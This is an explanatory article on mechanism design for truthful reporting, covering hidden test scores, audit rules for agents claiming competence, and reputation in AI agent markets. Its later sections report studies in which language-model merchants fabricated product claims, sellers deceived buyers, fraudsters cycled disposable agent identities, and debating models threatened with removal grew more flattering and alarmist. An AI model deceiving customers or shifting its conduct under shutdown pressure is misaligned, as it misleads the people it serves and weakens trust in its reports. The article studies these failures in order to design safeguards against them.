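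| Low | Missing | 20 | 80 |
| Missing | Low | 20 | 80 |
| Low | Low | 10 | 90 |

If nobody hid a score, the college would do best to accept the first four groups, where most applicants are qualified. It would then make 200 mistakes among 800 applicants, or 25%. But applicants with a low first score and a high second score will hide the first if they know this rule. Their applications then look the same as those of people who took only the second test, so the college accepts them too, and its mistakes rise to 240.

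The college therefore has to accept both of these groups or reject both. Rejecting them is better, because it turns away 90 qualified applicants, while accepting them would let in 110 unqualified ones. The college then makes 220 mistakes in total, an error rate of 27.5%. Requiring two scores would again lead to 240 mistakes, because the college would also reject the 60 qualified applicants who have a high first score and no second one.

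The best rule is therefore to accept everyone with a high first score and ignore the second test. Applicants gain nothing by hiding a score, since the second doesn't affect the decision and hiding the first leads to rejection.

### Partial verification

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, analysed *partial verification*, where the messages an agent can send depend on its type, so each type can pose as some other types but not all. For example, an applicant with a low first score and a high second score can pose as someone who took only the second test. Someone who took only the second test can't pose as an applicant with two scores, because nobody can submit a score they never received.

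*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) points out that selection would fail without such limits. All applicants want to get in, so if each could imitate any other, they would all make whichever report led to acceptance. In Alon and colleagues' grading schemes, agents imitated one another by spending effort, whereas hiding a score takes none. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) applies partial verification to AI agents, since a capable system can pose as a weak one but a weak system can't always fake greater ability.

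### When honesty is not enough

The revelation principle can fail under partial verification. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample with three types, such as sellers of poor, fair and good produce. Each seller can make its produce look one grade better, but not two. The buyer wants to accept fair and good produce and reject poor produce.

If the buyer accepts everything that looks fair or good, sellers of poor produce will make theirs look fair. If the buyer accepts only what looks good, sellers of fair produce will make theirs look good, but sellers of poor produce can't. The second rule therefore accepts all the fair and good produce and rejects the poor, as the buyer wants, but it relies on sellers of fair produce misreporting. No truthful mechanism can do the same, because it would have to accept honest reports of "fair", and sellers of poor produce can make that report too.

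This happens because poor can imitate fair and fair can imitate good, but poor can't imitate good. Imitation is *transitive* if, whenever A can imitate B and B can imitate C, A can also imitate C. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) explain in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* that Green and Laffont argued that the revelation principle is valid under this condition.

The proof is short when the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection. We can replace any rule with one that accepts every type that could have got accepted under the old rule. If A can imitate B and the new rule accepts B, then B could have made some report that the old rule accepted. By transitivity, A could have made that report too, so the new rule also accepts A, and A has no reason to pose as B.

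Hiding scores is transitive, because an applicant who could hide one score and then another could hide both at once. A college can therefore limit its search to truthful rules.

Some misreports are possible but costly. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) treats partial verification as the special case where each misreport costs either nothing or an infinite amount. In one example, a sale is worth $20 to the seller. For $10, the seller can dye decent produce to look fresh or rotten produce to look decent, but making rotten produce look fresh costs $30. The buyer should accept only produce that looks fresh, because sellers of decent produce will then buy the dye and still gain $10, while sellers of rotten produce would lose $10 by doing so.

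If the buyer can make payments, an honest rule also works here. The buyer could accept produce that looks decent or fresh and pay $10 to anyone who admits that their produce is rotten, which is as much as they could make by dyeing it. Kephart proves that payments extend the revelation principle to some cases where imitation is not transitive. However, a college is unlikely to pay applicants for admitting that they are unqualified.

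The buyer can also restore honesty by asking for evidence after the report. For example, a seller could truthfully say "fair", and the buyer could then ask for produce that looks good. But as Kephart notes, this doesn't make the rule easier to find, because the buyer still has to work out what evidence to request from each type.

Ball and Kattwinkel study tests that an impostor passes only some of the time. If honest agents always pass the test for their own type, the principal can use one fixed test for each type, whatever its goal, as long as any three types satisfy

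chance that A passes as C ≥ chance that A passes as B × chance that B passes as C.

For example, if poor produce passes as fair half the time and fair produce passes as good half the time, poor produce must pass as good at least a quarter of the time. When every probability is 0 or 1, this requirement is the same as transitivity.

### How hard it is to find the best rule

Zhang and colleagues prove that when the revelation principle fails, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard, even if the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection and every agent wants to be accepted. If the principal accepts a report, it accepts every type that can make that report, good or bad. The principal has to find the best combination of reports to accept, and 30 possible reports have more than a billion combinations.

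Even with transitivity, finding the best truthful rule that doesn't use lotteries is NP-hard if types want different things. This holds even when there are only three ordered outcomes and agents like an outcome less the further it is from their favourite. But when all types rank the outcomes the same way, as applicants to a college do, Zhang and colleagues can find the best such rule quickly by solving a *minimum cut* problem.

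To see how this works, take three of the groups from the college example, with 100 applicants each: high–high, low–high and missing–high. The college builds a graph in four steps:

1. It draws a point for each group and two more points, labelled Reject and Accept.
2. It draws an arrow from Reject to each group, with a capacity equal to the number of unqualified applicants in the group. These capacities are 10, 70 and 40, the mistakes the college makes if it accepts each group.
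3. It draws an arrow from each group to Accept, with a capacity equal to the number of qualified applicants. These are 90, 30 and 60, the mistakes it makes if it rejects each group.
4. Wherever one group can imitate another, it draws an arrow of infinite capacity from the imitator to the group it can imitate. High–high and low–high applicants can both hide their first score, so each of these groups has such an arrow to missing–high.

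A *cut* divides the points into two sides, with Reject on one and Accept on the other. Its capacity is the total capacity of the arrows from the Reject side to the Accept side. The table shows the main possibilities.

| Groups on the Accept side | Cost of the cut |
|---|---|
| None | 90 + 30 + 60 = 180 |
| High–high | 10 + 30 + 60 = 100 |
| High–high and low–high | 10 + 70 + 60 = 140 |
| High–high and missing–high | 10 + 30 + 40 + ∞ |
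| All three | 10 + 70 + 40 = 120 |

Without the infinite arrows, the fourth cut would have the smallest total weight, 80. But it puts low–high on the Reject side and missing–high on the Accept side, so the infinite arrow from low–high to missing–high makes its total weight infinite. An infinite arrow from the Accept side to the Reject side adds nothing to the total, because an accepted applicant has no reason to imitate a rejected one. The infinite arrows therefore exclude exactly the rules that give someone a reason to hide a score. Every other cut is a truthful rule, and its total weight is the number of mistakes the college makes under that rule.

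The minimum cut has a total capacity of 100 and accepts only high–high. Standard algorithms find it without checking every division, because its capacity equals the largest amount that can flow through the arrows from Reject to Accept. In this example, 10 units can flow through high–high, 30 can go directly through low–high, and 60 can pass through missing–high, including 20 that arrive through low–high. These flows total 100 units, so no cut can have a smaller capacity.

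If there are more outcomes, such as a waiting list or a scholarship, each group gets a chain of points, one for each outcome from worst to best. Where the cut crosses the chain determines the group's outcome. Arrows of infinite capacity between the chains ensure that each group's outcome is at least as good as that of any group it can imitate.

Lotteries can sometimes improve on these rules. Suppose two types can imitate each other, and a half scholarship is worth half as much to them as a full one. The principal wants to give one type a half scholarship and the other either a full scholarship or nothing. Without a lottery, both types must get the same outcome. With one, the principal can give the first type a half scholarship and toss a coin to decide whether the second gets a full scholarship or nothing. Both options are worth the same on average, so neither type has a reason to lie. When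 the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, a lottery never reduces the number of mistakes.

The method also extends to some costs that depend on the whole set of accepted groups, provided that the cost a group adds never rises as the set grows. A one-off cost of running a course meets this condition. Zhang and colleagues also mention limits on student numbers as an application, but a penalty for overfilling a course doesn't fit, because it raises the cost of each further acceptance.

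### Learning a rule from past applicants

The minimum cut gives the best rule if the college knows how many applicants of each type are qualified. In practice, the college has only a sample of past applicants, and with detailed features most new applicants will match nobody in the sample. For instance, if scores can take any value between 0 and 1, a new applicant with two scores will almost certainly have a combination the college has never seen. The minimum-cut classifier rejects such an applicant.

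Krishnaswamy and colleagues therefore look for simpler truthful classifiers. They prove that every truthful classifier is equivalent to a list of tests, each of which requires certain features. An applicant fails a test if any feature it requires is missing, and is accepted if they pass at least one test. For example, a bank might approve borrowers who report either an income above $60,000 or both an income above $40,000 and a clean credit history. A borrower gains nothing by hiding a feature, because reporting it can help them pass a test but can't make them fail one.

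Every truthful classifier has this form because, for each set of features, the rule it applies to people with exactly those features can serve as a test on the list. Anyone with more features could hide the extra ones and be judged by that rule, so a truthful classifier must already accept anyone who would pass it that way.

The paper's *hill-climbing* method learns such a list. It starts with several sets of features and an ordinary classifier for each set. It then retrains the classifiers one at a time, each on only those past applicants whom all the others reject, since no classifier can undo another's acceptance. Retraining never increases the number of mistakes on the sample, and the method stops when a full round no longer reduces that number. In Krishnaswamy and colleagues' experiments, it usually needed no more than five rounds. The main limitation is the number of possible feature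 sets, which is 16 for four features but more than a million for 20, so the user has to choose a few of them.

A second method adapts *logistic regression*, which adds up all the features with weights and accepts applicants whose total is high enough. Krishnaswamy and colleagues rescale every feature so that it is never negative, count a missing feature as zero and forbid negative weights, so hiding a feature can't raise the total. During training, they reset a weight to zero whenever it becomes negative. The paper's pseudocode applies the same limit to the constant term, which would make the classifier accept everyone. This is probably a slip, because the text restricts only the weights on features.

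The result is a linear mechanism like those of Kleinberg and Raghavan, but here the weights must be non-negative to prevent applicants from hiding features. The method would therefore ignore features that are bad signs, such as missed payments, because it can't give them a negative weight. One solution is to replace the number of missed payments with ten minus that number, so that borrowers earn points for showing that they missed few. Another is to divide a feature into ranges and give each range its own non-negative weight, which worked better in practice.

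### Results on credit data

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested these methods on credit records from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan, with 690 to 30,000 records in each dataset. They dropped records until good and bad outcomes were equally common, so random guessing would be right half the time. They also deleted 20% of the values at random to represent features missing for innocent reasons. Each figure is an average over 100 runs.

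They compared their methods with two common ways of handling missing data. *Imputation* fills each gap with the average or most common value, and *reduced-feature modelling* trains a separate model for each combination of available features. Both used ordinary logistic regression. The table shows the percentage of applicants classified correctly using four features, with numerical ones divided into ranges. For the two common methods, the first figure assumes applicants report everything, and the second assumes they leave out whatever hurts them.

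| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing | 79.4 | 64.1 | 69.2 | 65.0 |
| Minimum cut | 78.9 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 64.9 |
| Non-negative logistic regression | 80.0 | 65.1 | 69.8 | 64.6 |
| Imputation | 79.9 → 76.2 | 65.2 → 57.7 | 71.9 → 63.1 | 68.6 → 54.1 |
| Reduced-feature modelling | 79.6 → 54.2 | 63.3 → 51.6 | 70.8 → 52.2 | 68.4 → 58.7 |

The truthful methods need only one figure because applicants don't benefit from hiding features. Imputation is vulnerable because applicants gain by leaving out any value that is worse than the one that would replace it. Under reduced-feature modelling, applicants can choose among many models by deciding which features to report, and often one of those models will accept them.

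Some methods depend heavily on dividing features into ranges. Without this step, the minimum cut did no better than guessing on the Polish data, and neither did non-negative logistic regression on the Taiwanese data, while hill-climbing stayed at about 65% on both. Imputation also did well on the Australian data, where hiding reduced its accuracy by only half a percentage point. The values it filled in there mostly counted against applicants, so they had little reason to leave anything out.

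When the methods used all the features and applicants could hide some of them, non-negative logistic regression did best on all four datasets, scoring 80.5% for Australia, 65.3% for Germany, 77.3% for Poland and 66.7% for Taiwan. Imputation fell to about 50% for Poland and Taiwan. The minimum cut scored between 50% and 55% on all four datasets because almost no applicant matched one in its training data.

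These tests used real records but simulated applicants leaving out features. The classifiers were trained on data from which nothing had been deliberately withheld, although some values were missing at random. A real lender's past applicants may have left out unfavourable features, and Krishnaswamy and colleagues leave open how to train a truthful classifier on such data.

### What truthfulness costs and who pays

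In the credit experiments, preventing applicants from hiding features usually reduced accuracy only slightly. With all the features, non-negative logistic regression was 0.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than imputation would be if everyone were honest. In the college example, the corresponding loss in accuracy is 2.5 points.

But this loss comes from applicants' ability to hide their scores, and the college can't avoid it by giving up truthfulness. Hiding is transitive, so any rule that tolerates it has a truthful equivalent that accepts the same people. In the produce example, where imitation is not transitive, insisting on honesty does make the buyer worse off, because only a rule that sellers respond to dishonestly gets the buyer what it wants.

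In the college example, the harm falls mostly on applicants who took only the second test and did well. The college rejects 60 qualified people in this group because others could imitate them. If there were only 40 applicants with a low first score and a high second one, instead of 100, accepting both groups would be better. The college would then make 16 more mistakes among the potential imitators but 20 fewer among those who took one test. With 100 applicants in each group, accepting both is also better if turning away a qualified applicant is at least 1.23 times as bad as admitting an unqualified one. The minimum-cut method can account for how bad each kind of mistake is by multiplying the capacities of the arrows to Accept.

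Krishnaswamy and colleagues warn that truthful classifiers may disadvantage groups with more missing data, such as immigrants without a credit history. They consider this partly unavoidable, because if a classifier accepted people who reported no features, anyone could be accepted by hiding all of theirs.

Keeping the rule secret is an unreliable alternative. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, 2025) studies agents that can't see the current classifier, so they alter their features in response to an average of past ones. Depending on how long the agents remember old classifiers, the decision-maker can make many times more mistakes than if it had published each one. These agents change features instead of withholding them. When agents can withhold features, a truthful classifier doesn't need secrecy, because knowing the rule gives them no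 reason to hide anything.

A principal may do better by making agents pay for tests. In *Classification with Few Tests Through Self-Selection* (2021), Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer consider good and bad agents that pay for each test and can stop at any time. Suppose acceptance is worth $100, a test costs $20, and the principal accepts anyone who eventually passes. Each attempt is worth $50 on average to a good agent that passes half the time, so it keeps trying until it passes. An attempt is worth only $10 to a bad agent that passes a tenth of the time, so it never starts. The principal then makes no mistakes, even though the test is often wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove that such perfect separation is possible as long as the two kinds of agent's test results differ at all, and that no agent needs more than a fixed number of tests. Under the simple rule above, however, a bad agent that valued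 acceptance at $300 would also keep trying.

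## Agents that report their own competence

A software agent that describes its own ability can write "expert" as easily as "beginner", unlike an applicant, who can hide a test score but can't submit one they never received. The principal therefore needs a way to check some of the agent's claims.

### Agent directories as a market for lemons

AI agents increasingly find other agents in public directories and pass parts of a job to them. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, notes that directory entries under two common standards, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, list an agent's skills and how to call them but have no field for how often the agent gets the answer right. A planning agent that needs a summary of a contract's indemnity clauses therefore can't tell from the entries which agent is reliable and which is a cheap one that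 mixes up who indemnifies whom.

The economist George Akerlof described the consequences for used cars in 1970. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad pay an average price, which drives out the owners of good ones. Mittal applies this to agents. Suppose weak agents succeed 55% of the time and strong ones 92%, and a success is worth $1 to the caller. Callers would pay 55 cents for a weak agent and 92 cents for a strong one if they could tell them apart. If they can't, and half the agents are strong, they pay about 74 cents for any agent. No advertisement changes this in equilibrium, because weak agents would copy any advertisement that led callers to pay more.

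Now suppose that being strong costs an agent an extra 10 cents per task. Its quality has no effect on the price it gets, so it saves money by switching to a cheaper model. When all the strong agents do this, the price falls to 55 cents, even though callers would have paid 37 cents more for the better work. The loss grows when agents delegate in a chain. If each of five agents in a row succeeds independently 55% of the time, the final result is right only 5% of the time.

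Mittal proposes three remedies:

- *Descriptors*: an entry gives a success rate along with the evidence for it, including the benchmark, the date and the model version, and it expires after a set time.
- *Screening*: callers send tasks whose answers they already know, or an independent evaluator publishes test results that others can reproduce.
- *Reputation*: a shared record tracks how each agent's past work turned out, and a change of model triggers a new check.

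Credentials work if faking competence costs more than it earns. Suppose a credential raises an agent's price by 37 cents per task. It costs a strong agent 5 cents per task and a weak agent more, because a weak agent needs extra attempts or outside help to pass. Strong agents will get the credential, and weak agents won't as long as it costs them more than 37 cents. A strong agent gains 32 cents per task from the credential, so becoming strong is worthwhile for any agent that can do so for less than that.

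Mittal supports this with proofs and a simulation that uses made-up success rates, so it remains unknown how high the cost of faking would have to be in a real directory. The remedies also fail for tasks whose results nobody can check. Many false claims are honest mistakes, because a language model can be wrong about its own ability. A rule that rewards honesty can't correct an agent that believes what it reports. Most of the theory below assumes that agents know how good they are.

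### Auditing only the high claims

Screening every agent takes a lot of resources. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) works out how much screening a principal can skip. Its main example is a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can call some of them in for a supervised retake.

Each agent has a competence between 0 and 1, reports a level and wants the highest possible grade. An agent that would rather look weak poses a different problem. For now, we assume that an audit reveals competence exactly. Meir and colleagues require that honesty be a dominant strategy, that an honest agent never get a grade below its competence, even if others lie, and that no grade fall below minus a fixed penalty. If the penalty is zero, a liar can lose its grade but nothing more, which is called limited liability.

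Auditing everyone meets these requirements, and so does giving everyone a grade of 1 without any audits. Meir and colleagues propose a rule between these extremes, based on a cutoff:

1. An agent that reports the cutoff or less gets the cutoff as its grade, with no audit.
2. An agent that reports a higher level t faces an audit with probability (t − cutoff) / (t + penalty).
3. If there is no audit, or if the audit confirms the report, the agent gets the grade t. If the audit contradicts the report, the agent gets minus the penalty.

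Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and the penalty is zero. A report of 0.8 then leads to an audit with probability 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%. An agent with competence 0.3 that reports 0.8 gets 0.8 with probability 62.5% and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.5, the same as it would get for an honest report. An agent with competence 0.6 also averages 0.5 by reporting 0.8, but would get more by telling the truth.

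The same holds for every exaggerated report above the cutoff. If q is the probability of an audit, a lie of t earns on average

(1 − q)·t − q·penalty = t − q·(t + penalty) = t − (t − cutoff) = cutoff.

An agent that falsely reports at or below the cutoff also earns the cutoff. An honest agent earns at least that much, so no agent gains by lying.

The drawback of this rule is that agents below the cutoff get better grades than they deserve. The table shows how the cutoff affects audits and grades if competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

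| Cutoff | Agents audited, no penalty | Agents audited, penalty of 1 | Average inflation of grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 31% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 16% | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 7% | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 3% | 2% | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |

### Why no other rule does better

Meir and colleagues prove that for any rule that meets the three requirements, there is a cutoff rule that audits no more agents and inflates grades no more than that rule does, however competence is distributed.

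The proof starts with an arbitrary rule and changes it so that every liar caught by an audit gets the maximum penalty. This makes lying less attractive without changing honest agents' grades. If L is the highest grade a liar can now expect, every honest agent must expect at least L, or it would lie. Agents with competence below L therefore expect at least L, so the rule inflates grades at least as much as a cutoff rule with its cutoff at L.

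The rule must also audit at least as often as the cutoff rule. An honest agent must always get at least its competence, so an unaudited report of t has to earn at least t. If the rule audits that report with probability q, a liar who reports t expects at least (1 − q)·t − q·penalty. That can't exceed L, so q must be at least (t − L) / (t + penalty), which is the cutoff rule's audit probability.

Under limited liability, a principal that faces some agents with no competence must either audit everyone or inflate some grades. When few agents are weak, the same amount of auditing leaves less inflation. Meir and colleagues calculate that, for the distribution of SAT scores, auditing 20% of students would keep average inflation below 5% of the grade. If the principal knows that every agent reaches some minimum level of competence, it can set the cutoff there without inflating any grades.

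A principal that doesn't know the distribution can estimate it from the reports. It sets each agent's cutoff using the other agents' reports, so that no agent can influence its own cutoff. With 100 agents, this adds at most 0.01 to average inflation and requires no extra audits.

### When audits are noisy

Tests of AI agents rarely reveal competence exactly. An agent that solves 80% of tasks will typically score a few points above or below 80 on a test of 100 tasks. The cutoff rule would then punish honest agents whose scores don't match their reports. Meir and colleagues therefore relax the second requirement, so that an honest agent need only get at least its competence on average.

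A *proper scoring rule* can keep agents honest. It pays for a forecast, and the expected payment is highest when the forecaster states its true belief. Here the forecast is the agent's report x of its competence, and the outcome is its test score s. One proper scoring rule pays 2·s·x − x². An agent with a competence of 0.8 has an expected payment of 0.64 if it reports 0.8, but only 0.60 if it reports either 0.6 or 1.

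Applying the scoring rule only to audited agents doesn't induce truthful reports. Suppose the principal audits half the agents at random and gives the rest whatever grade they reported. An agent with a competence of 0.6 then expects a grade of 0.48 if it reports honestly and 0.60 if it claims to be perfect. Meir and colleagues prove that changing the audit probabilities can't fix this unless the principal audits everyone.

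Their solution sets the audit probability and the grades together, so that the average over both cases follows a proper scoring rule. In the simplest version, the principal audits a report of x with probability x. An agent that avoids an audit gets x + ¼, and one that faces an audit gets 2·s − ¾. An agent with competence t that reports x therefore expects

x·(2·t − ¾) + (1 − x)·(x + ¼) = ¼ + 2·t·x − x².

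This is highest when x equals t. An honest agent then expects t + (t − ½)², which is at least its competence t.

If competence is spread evenly, this rule audits half the agents and inflates grades by 0.083 on average. If audits were exact, a cutoff rule with the same maximum penalty of ¾ and the same inflation would audit only about 11% of them, so noise greatly increases the auditing needed to keep agents honest in this example. More elaborate versions of the rule reduce the inflation but need more audits or harsher penalties. Meir and colleagues have not shown that these rules are the best possible. They conjecture that under limited liability, the principal can do no better than give a random share of agents the top grade and test all the others.

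Noise matters much less if the principal knows exactly how many agents there are at each level. It can then test only the agents who claim the highest level claimed by more agents than are actually at it. If three of ten agents are experts and four claim to be, it tests those four with a scoring rule. In the only equilibrium, all agents are honest and nobody is tested. Meir and colleagues call this a toy mechanism, since a principal will rarely know these exact counts. A principal that has no test must compare agents' reports with one another.

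### Audit risk as part of the scoring rule

In strategic classification, faking a feature usually takes some effort or money, and most researchers have treated the scoring rule as the principal's only tool. With only that tool, a lender that knows applicants can easily fake a feature has to give it less weight, even if it predicts repayment well. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the lender choose audits at the same time as the scoring rule.

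In their example, a rejected applicant can qualify by earning a credential, inflating their income or misreporting their assets. A loan is worth 1 to the applicant and getting caught faking is worth −1, so getting caught lowers the applicant's payoff by 2. The table shows the cost of each option, including the expected loss from getting caught.

| Way to qualify | No audits | 5% chance of detection | 40% chance of detection |
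|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Inflate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Misreport assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

At 5% the applicant misreports their assets, and at 40% they earn the credential. Faking does not pay if

chance of detection × loss when caught ≥ saving from faking.

Misreporting assets saves 0.4, so a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The lender can then keep using the asset figure. How easy a feature is to game therefore depends partly on how the institution checks it. If two lenders have the same scoring rule and the same kinds of applicant but different checks, applicants can commit fraud at one and make real improvements at the other.

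More auditing can make things worse, because audits also flag some honest people. Suppose unqualified applicants have no honest way to qualify, faking itself lowers their payoff by 0.2, and audits flag honest applicants a fifth as often as they catch fakers. A 40% chance of detection removes any gain from faking, and audits then wrongly flag 8% of honest applicants. Raising the chance of detection to 80% deters nobody else and wrongly flags 16% of honest applicants.

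The applicant responds only to the probability of detection multiplied by the loss if caught, so a lender can get the same deterrence from frequent checks with mild penalties or rare checks with severe ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm to wrongly accused applicants prefers the severest penalty allowed. A planner who counts that harm would use milder penalties and check more often.

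Deciding which features to check can be hard because applicants may have several fakes to choose from, and blocking one is useless while another remains open. With a fixed limit on total auditing, finding the allocation that deters the most gaming is NP-hard. A fast algorithm exists if the firm can instead buy as many checks as it likes at a constant price. These results come from theory and simulations, so they don't show how much real lenders or AI marketplaces would gain.

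### Language-model merchants and a reputation penalty

Sometimes the principal can't audit at all. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a marketplace where language models write product listings and the platform sees only customers' complaints. They built the marketplace from real catalogues and used four older models: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

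The fabrication rate is the share of added claims that the product's record doesn't support. Models that were told to be honest but pressured to compete had rates of 63–80%. One of the two competitive prompts also told them to "ignore generic disclaimers", which may have weakened the honesty instruction. Six wordings of that instruction made little difference in most cases. The main exception was a warning about complaints and penalties, which cut the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini under one kind of pressure. Language-model buyers preferred listings with fabricated features at least 80% of the time.

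The proposed remedy lowers a merchant's rating after each round by

c · (1 + λ·r) · max(0, D – τ).

Here r is the merchant's current rating, from 0 to 1, D is its complaint rate, and c sets the overall severity. The tolerance τ protects honest merchants, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues set it at 7.5%, above a false complaint rate of 5%. The factor λ makes the penalty harsher for highly rated merchants, whose customers are less suspicious and so complain less about the same lie. With λ at 3.6, the penalty for a complaint rate of 17.5% is 4.6 times as large for a merchant with the top rating as for one with the lowest. The size of λ depends on an assumption about how trust affects complaints, and the platform can't check that assumption from complaints alone.

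In the simulations, honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91% under a flat penalty with no tolerance and 96% under three established reputation rules.

The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. Yang and colleagues therefore added a reflection step, a short note that appears after a merchant's rating falls. To separate the note's effect from the penalty's, they compared four conditions, including a placebo. The placebo was a general reminder to review the listing, similar in length to the real note and shown in the same rounds.

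| Penalty | Note | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Baseline |
| No | Placebo | Within 4 percentage points of the baseline |
| Yes | Placebo | About the same as the placebo without a penalty |
| Yes | Reflection | 17 to 62 points lower than the placebo without a penalty |

In the last row, the note stays in the prompt after the first fall in rating. This version reduced fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, to 16% (Gemma) and 20% (Llama), and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed models. When the note appeared only right after a fall, merchants went back to fabricating once their rating recovered.

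The merchants lied when there was no penalty and stopped when lying reduced their sales, so Yang and colleagues conclude that self-interest made them honest. But the merchants may simply have been following an instruction. The note in their prompts contained no mention of honesty, but it did include a statement that the merchant's latest change had caused the fall in sales and an instruction to reverse it. No condition tested this note without a penalty, so the experiment can't rule out that explanation. Losing sales without such a note did not make these models more honest. A platform also can't normally write its merchants' prompts, so it would depend on sellers to add the note themselves.

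Merchants might also try to keep their complaints just below the tolerance. Those told to do so misjudged it and fabricated 47–77% of their added claims, so they lost their ratings. A merchant that calculated perfectly would escape the penalty but could mislead only 2.3% of buyers, or 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complained. The penalty stops working when misled customers complain barely more often than satisfied ones. This is likely for a claim such as "organic", which customers can't check even after they buy.

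### What audits and reputation need

To use an audit, the principal needs a test it can run when it chooses and the power to withhold a grade or payment. An audit works on an agent's first job. Reputation needs no such test, but customers have to notice and report bad work, and the agent has to care about future business under the same name.

Reputation is weak when trades are rare or about to end. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 agents play experts and customers for 16 rounds in a market where customers can't tell which treatment they need. In theory, a self-interested expert has no reason to be honest in the last round. Customers expect this, so honesty in the round before gains the expert nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the simulations, letting customers recognise experts had small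 and inconsistent effects on fraud. Experts instructed to care about fairness or overall efficiency rarely cheated.

Reputation is weakened further when an agent can change its identity. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that can take its customers' money and start again under a new name. Suppose it handles $1,000 a month for a 5% fee, could steal 60% of the money, and needs $20 to set up a new identity. Stealing gains it $530 more than this month's fee, so theft is profitable unless the agent would then go at least 11 months without income. For an agent that handles $100 a month, seven months without income would cancel the gain. A good reputation makes honesty more valuable, but it also attracts more money to steal, and the fixed cost of a new identity matters less as the business grows.

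In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market in which one fraudster ran several of the twelve sellers and replaced any of its own whose rating fell below 0.3 with a new one rated 0.8. The fraudster earned less than 5% of revenue with three fake sellers, but 10–17% with nine. Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings and fake ones ended at 0.4 to 0.5, yet the language-model buyers didn't use this difference consistently.

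The same person can also use many identities to review their own agents. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, an open standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, from its launch in January 2026 to mid-May. They flagged reviewers whose activity looked coordinated.

| Blockchain | Registered agents | Reviewers flagged as fake | Rated agents with no valid reviews left | Typical cost of a review |
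|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 50,985 | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 framework for agents that work across organisations, recommends tying each agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to one person. Where that is impossible, a market can make newcomers earn trust slowly, though this also burdens honest newcomers. Ratings can also rely on payments instead of reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a provider by how its payments connect to providers that the buyer already trusts. In the paper's simulations, manipulating the ratings cost attackers 20% of what the affected buyers spent.

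Audits are less vulnerable to disposable names. Under a cutoff rule with no penalty, a caught agent loses only its current grade, so a new name doesn't help it escape. But with a cutoff of 0.5, a worthless agent gets 0.5 without an audit, and if grades are worth money, someone could register a thousand such agents. Setting the cutoff at zero prevents this, but without a penalty the principal then has to audit every agent. With a penalty of 1, it would have to audit only 31% of them in the example above. It would have to collect a deposit in advance to enforce that penalty, because an agent that can disappear won't pay a fine.

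Deposits can support reputation too. If the agent in the theft example had to deposit $400, three months without income would be enough to deter it. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested a version in which buyers check sellers' claims. A seller can back a claim with a deposit, and a buyer who proves the claim false receives it, minus a fee. Suppose a good product sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, while a bad one costs $2. Passing off a bad product as good earns $8 instead of $4, but only $3 if the seller forfeits a $5 deposit. In markets where GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers, sellers lied when only ratings restrained them, and deposits reduced the deception. Deposits also tie up money that honest agents could use elsewhere.

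## Choosing among agents that vote on one another

A principal that can't test its agents can ask them about each other. Suppose five software agents, A through E, have worked on a project together, and the firm asks each to name another agent to lead the next one. C and D name A, E names B, and B names C. A thinks B is the best, but naming B would leave A and B tied with two votes each. A can win outright by withholding its vote from B and naming D instead.

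Numerical scores create the same problem. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) points out that when the agents with the highest total scores win, the others have a reason to mark them down. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) proposes that authors at machine-learning conferences rank summaries of one another's papers, and acknowledges that an author can gain by ranking competing papers low.

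The stakes could be higher for AI systems. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, mention proposals to let AI systems vote on which of them are misaligned and then destroy those systems. They consider it naive to expect an honest vote from a system that is at risk. Similar pressure already affects how models argue. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, told debating models that the loser would be "removed from the platform". In debates on social topics, a combined score for exaggeration, flattery, alarmism and personal attacks rose from 0.27 to 1.18. The score rates the models' arguments, so it doesn't show whether they would vote dishonestly.

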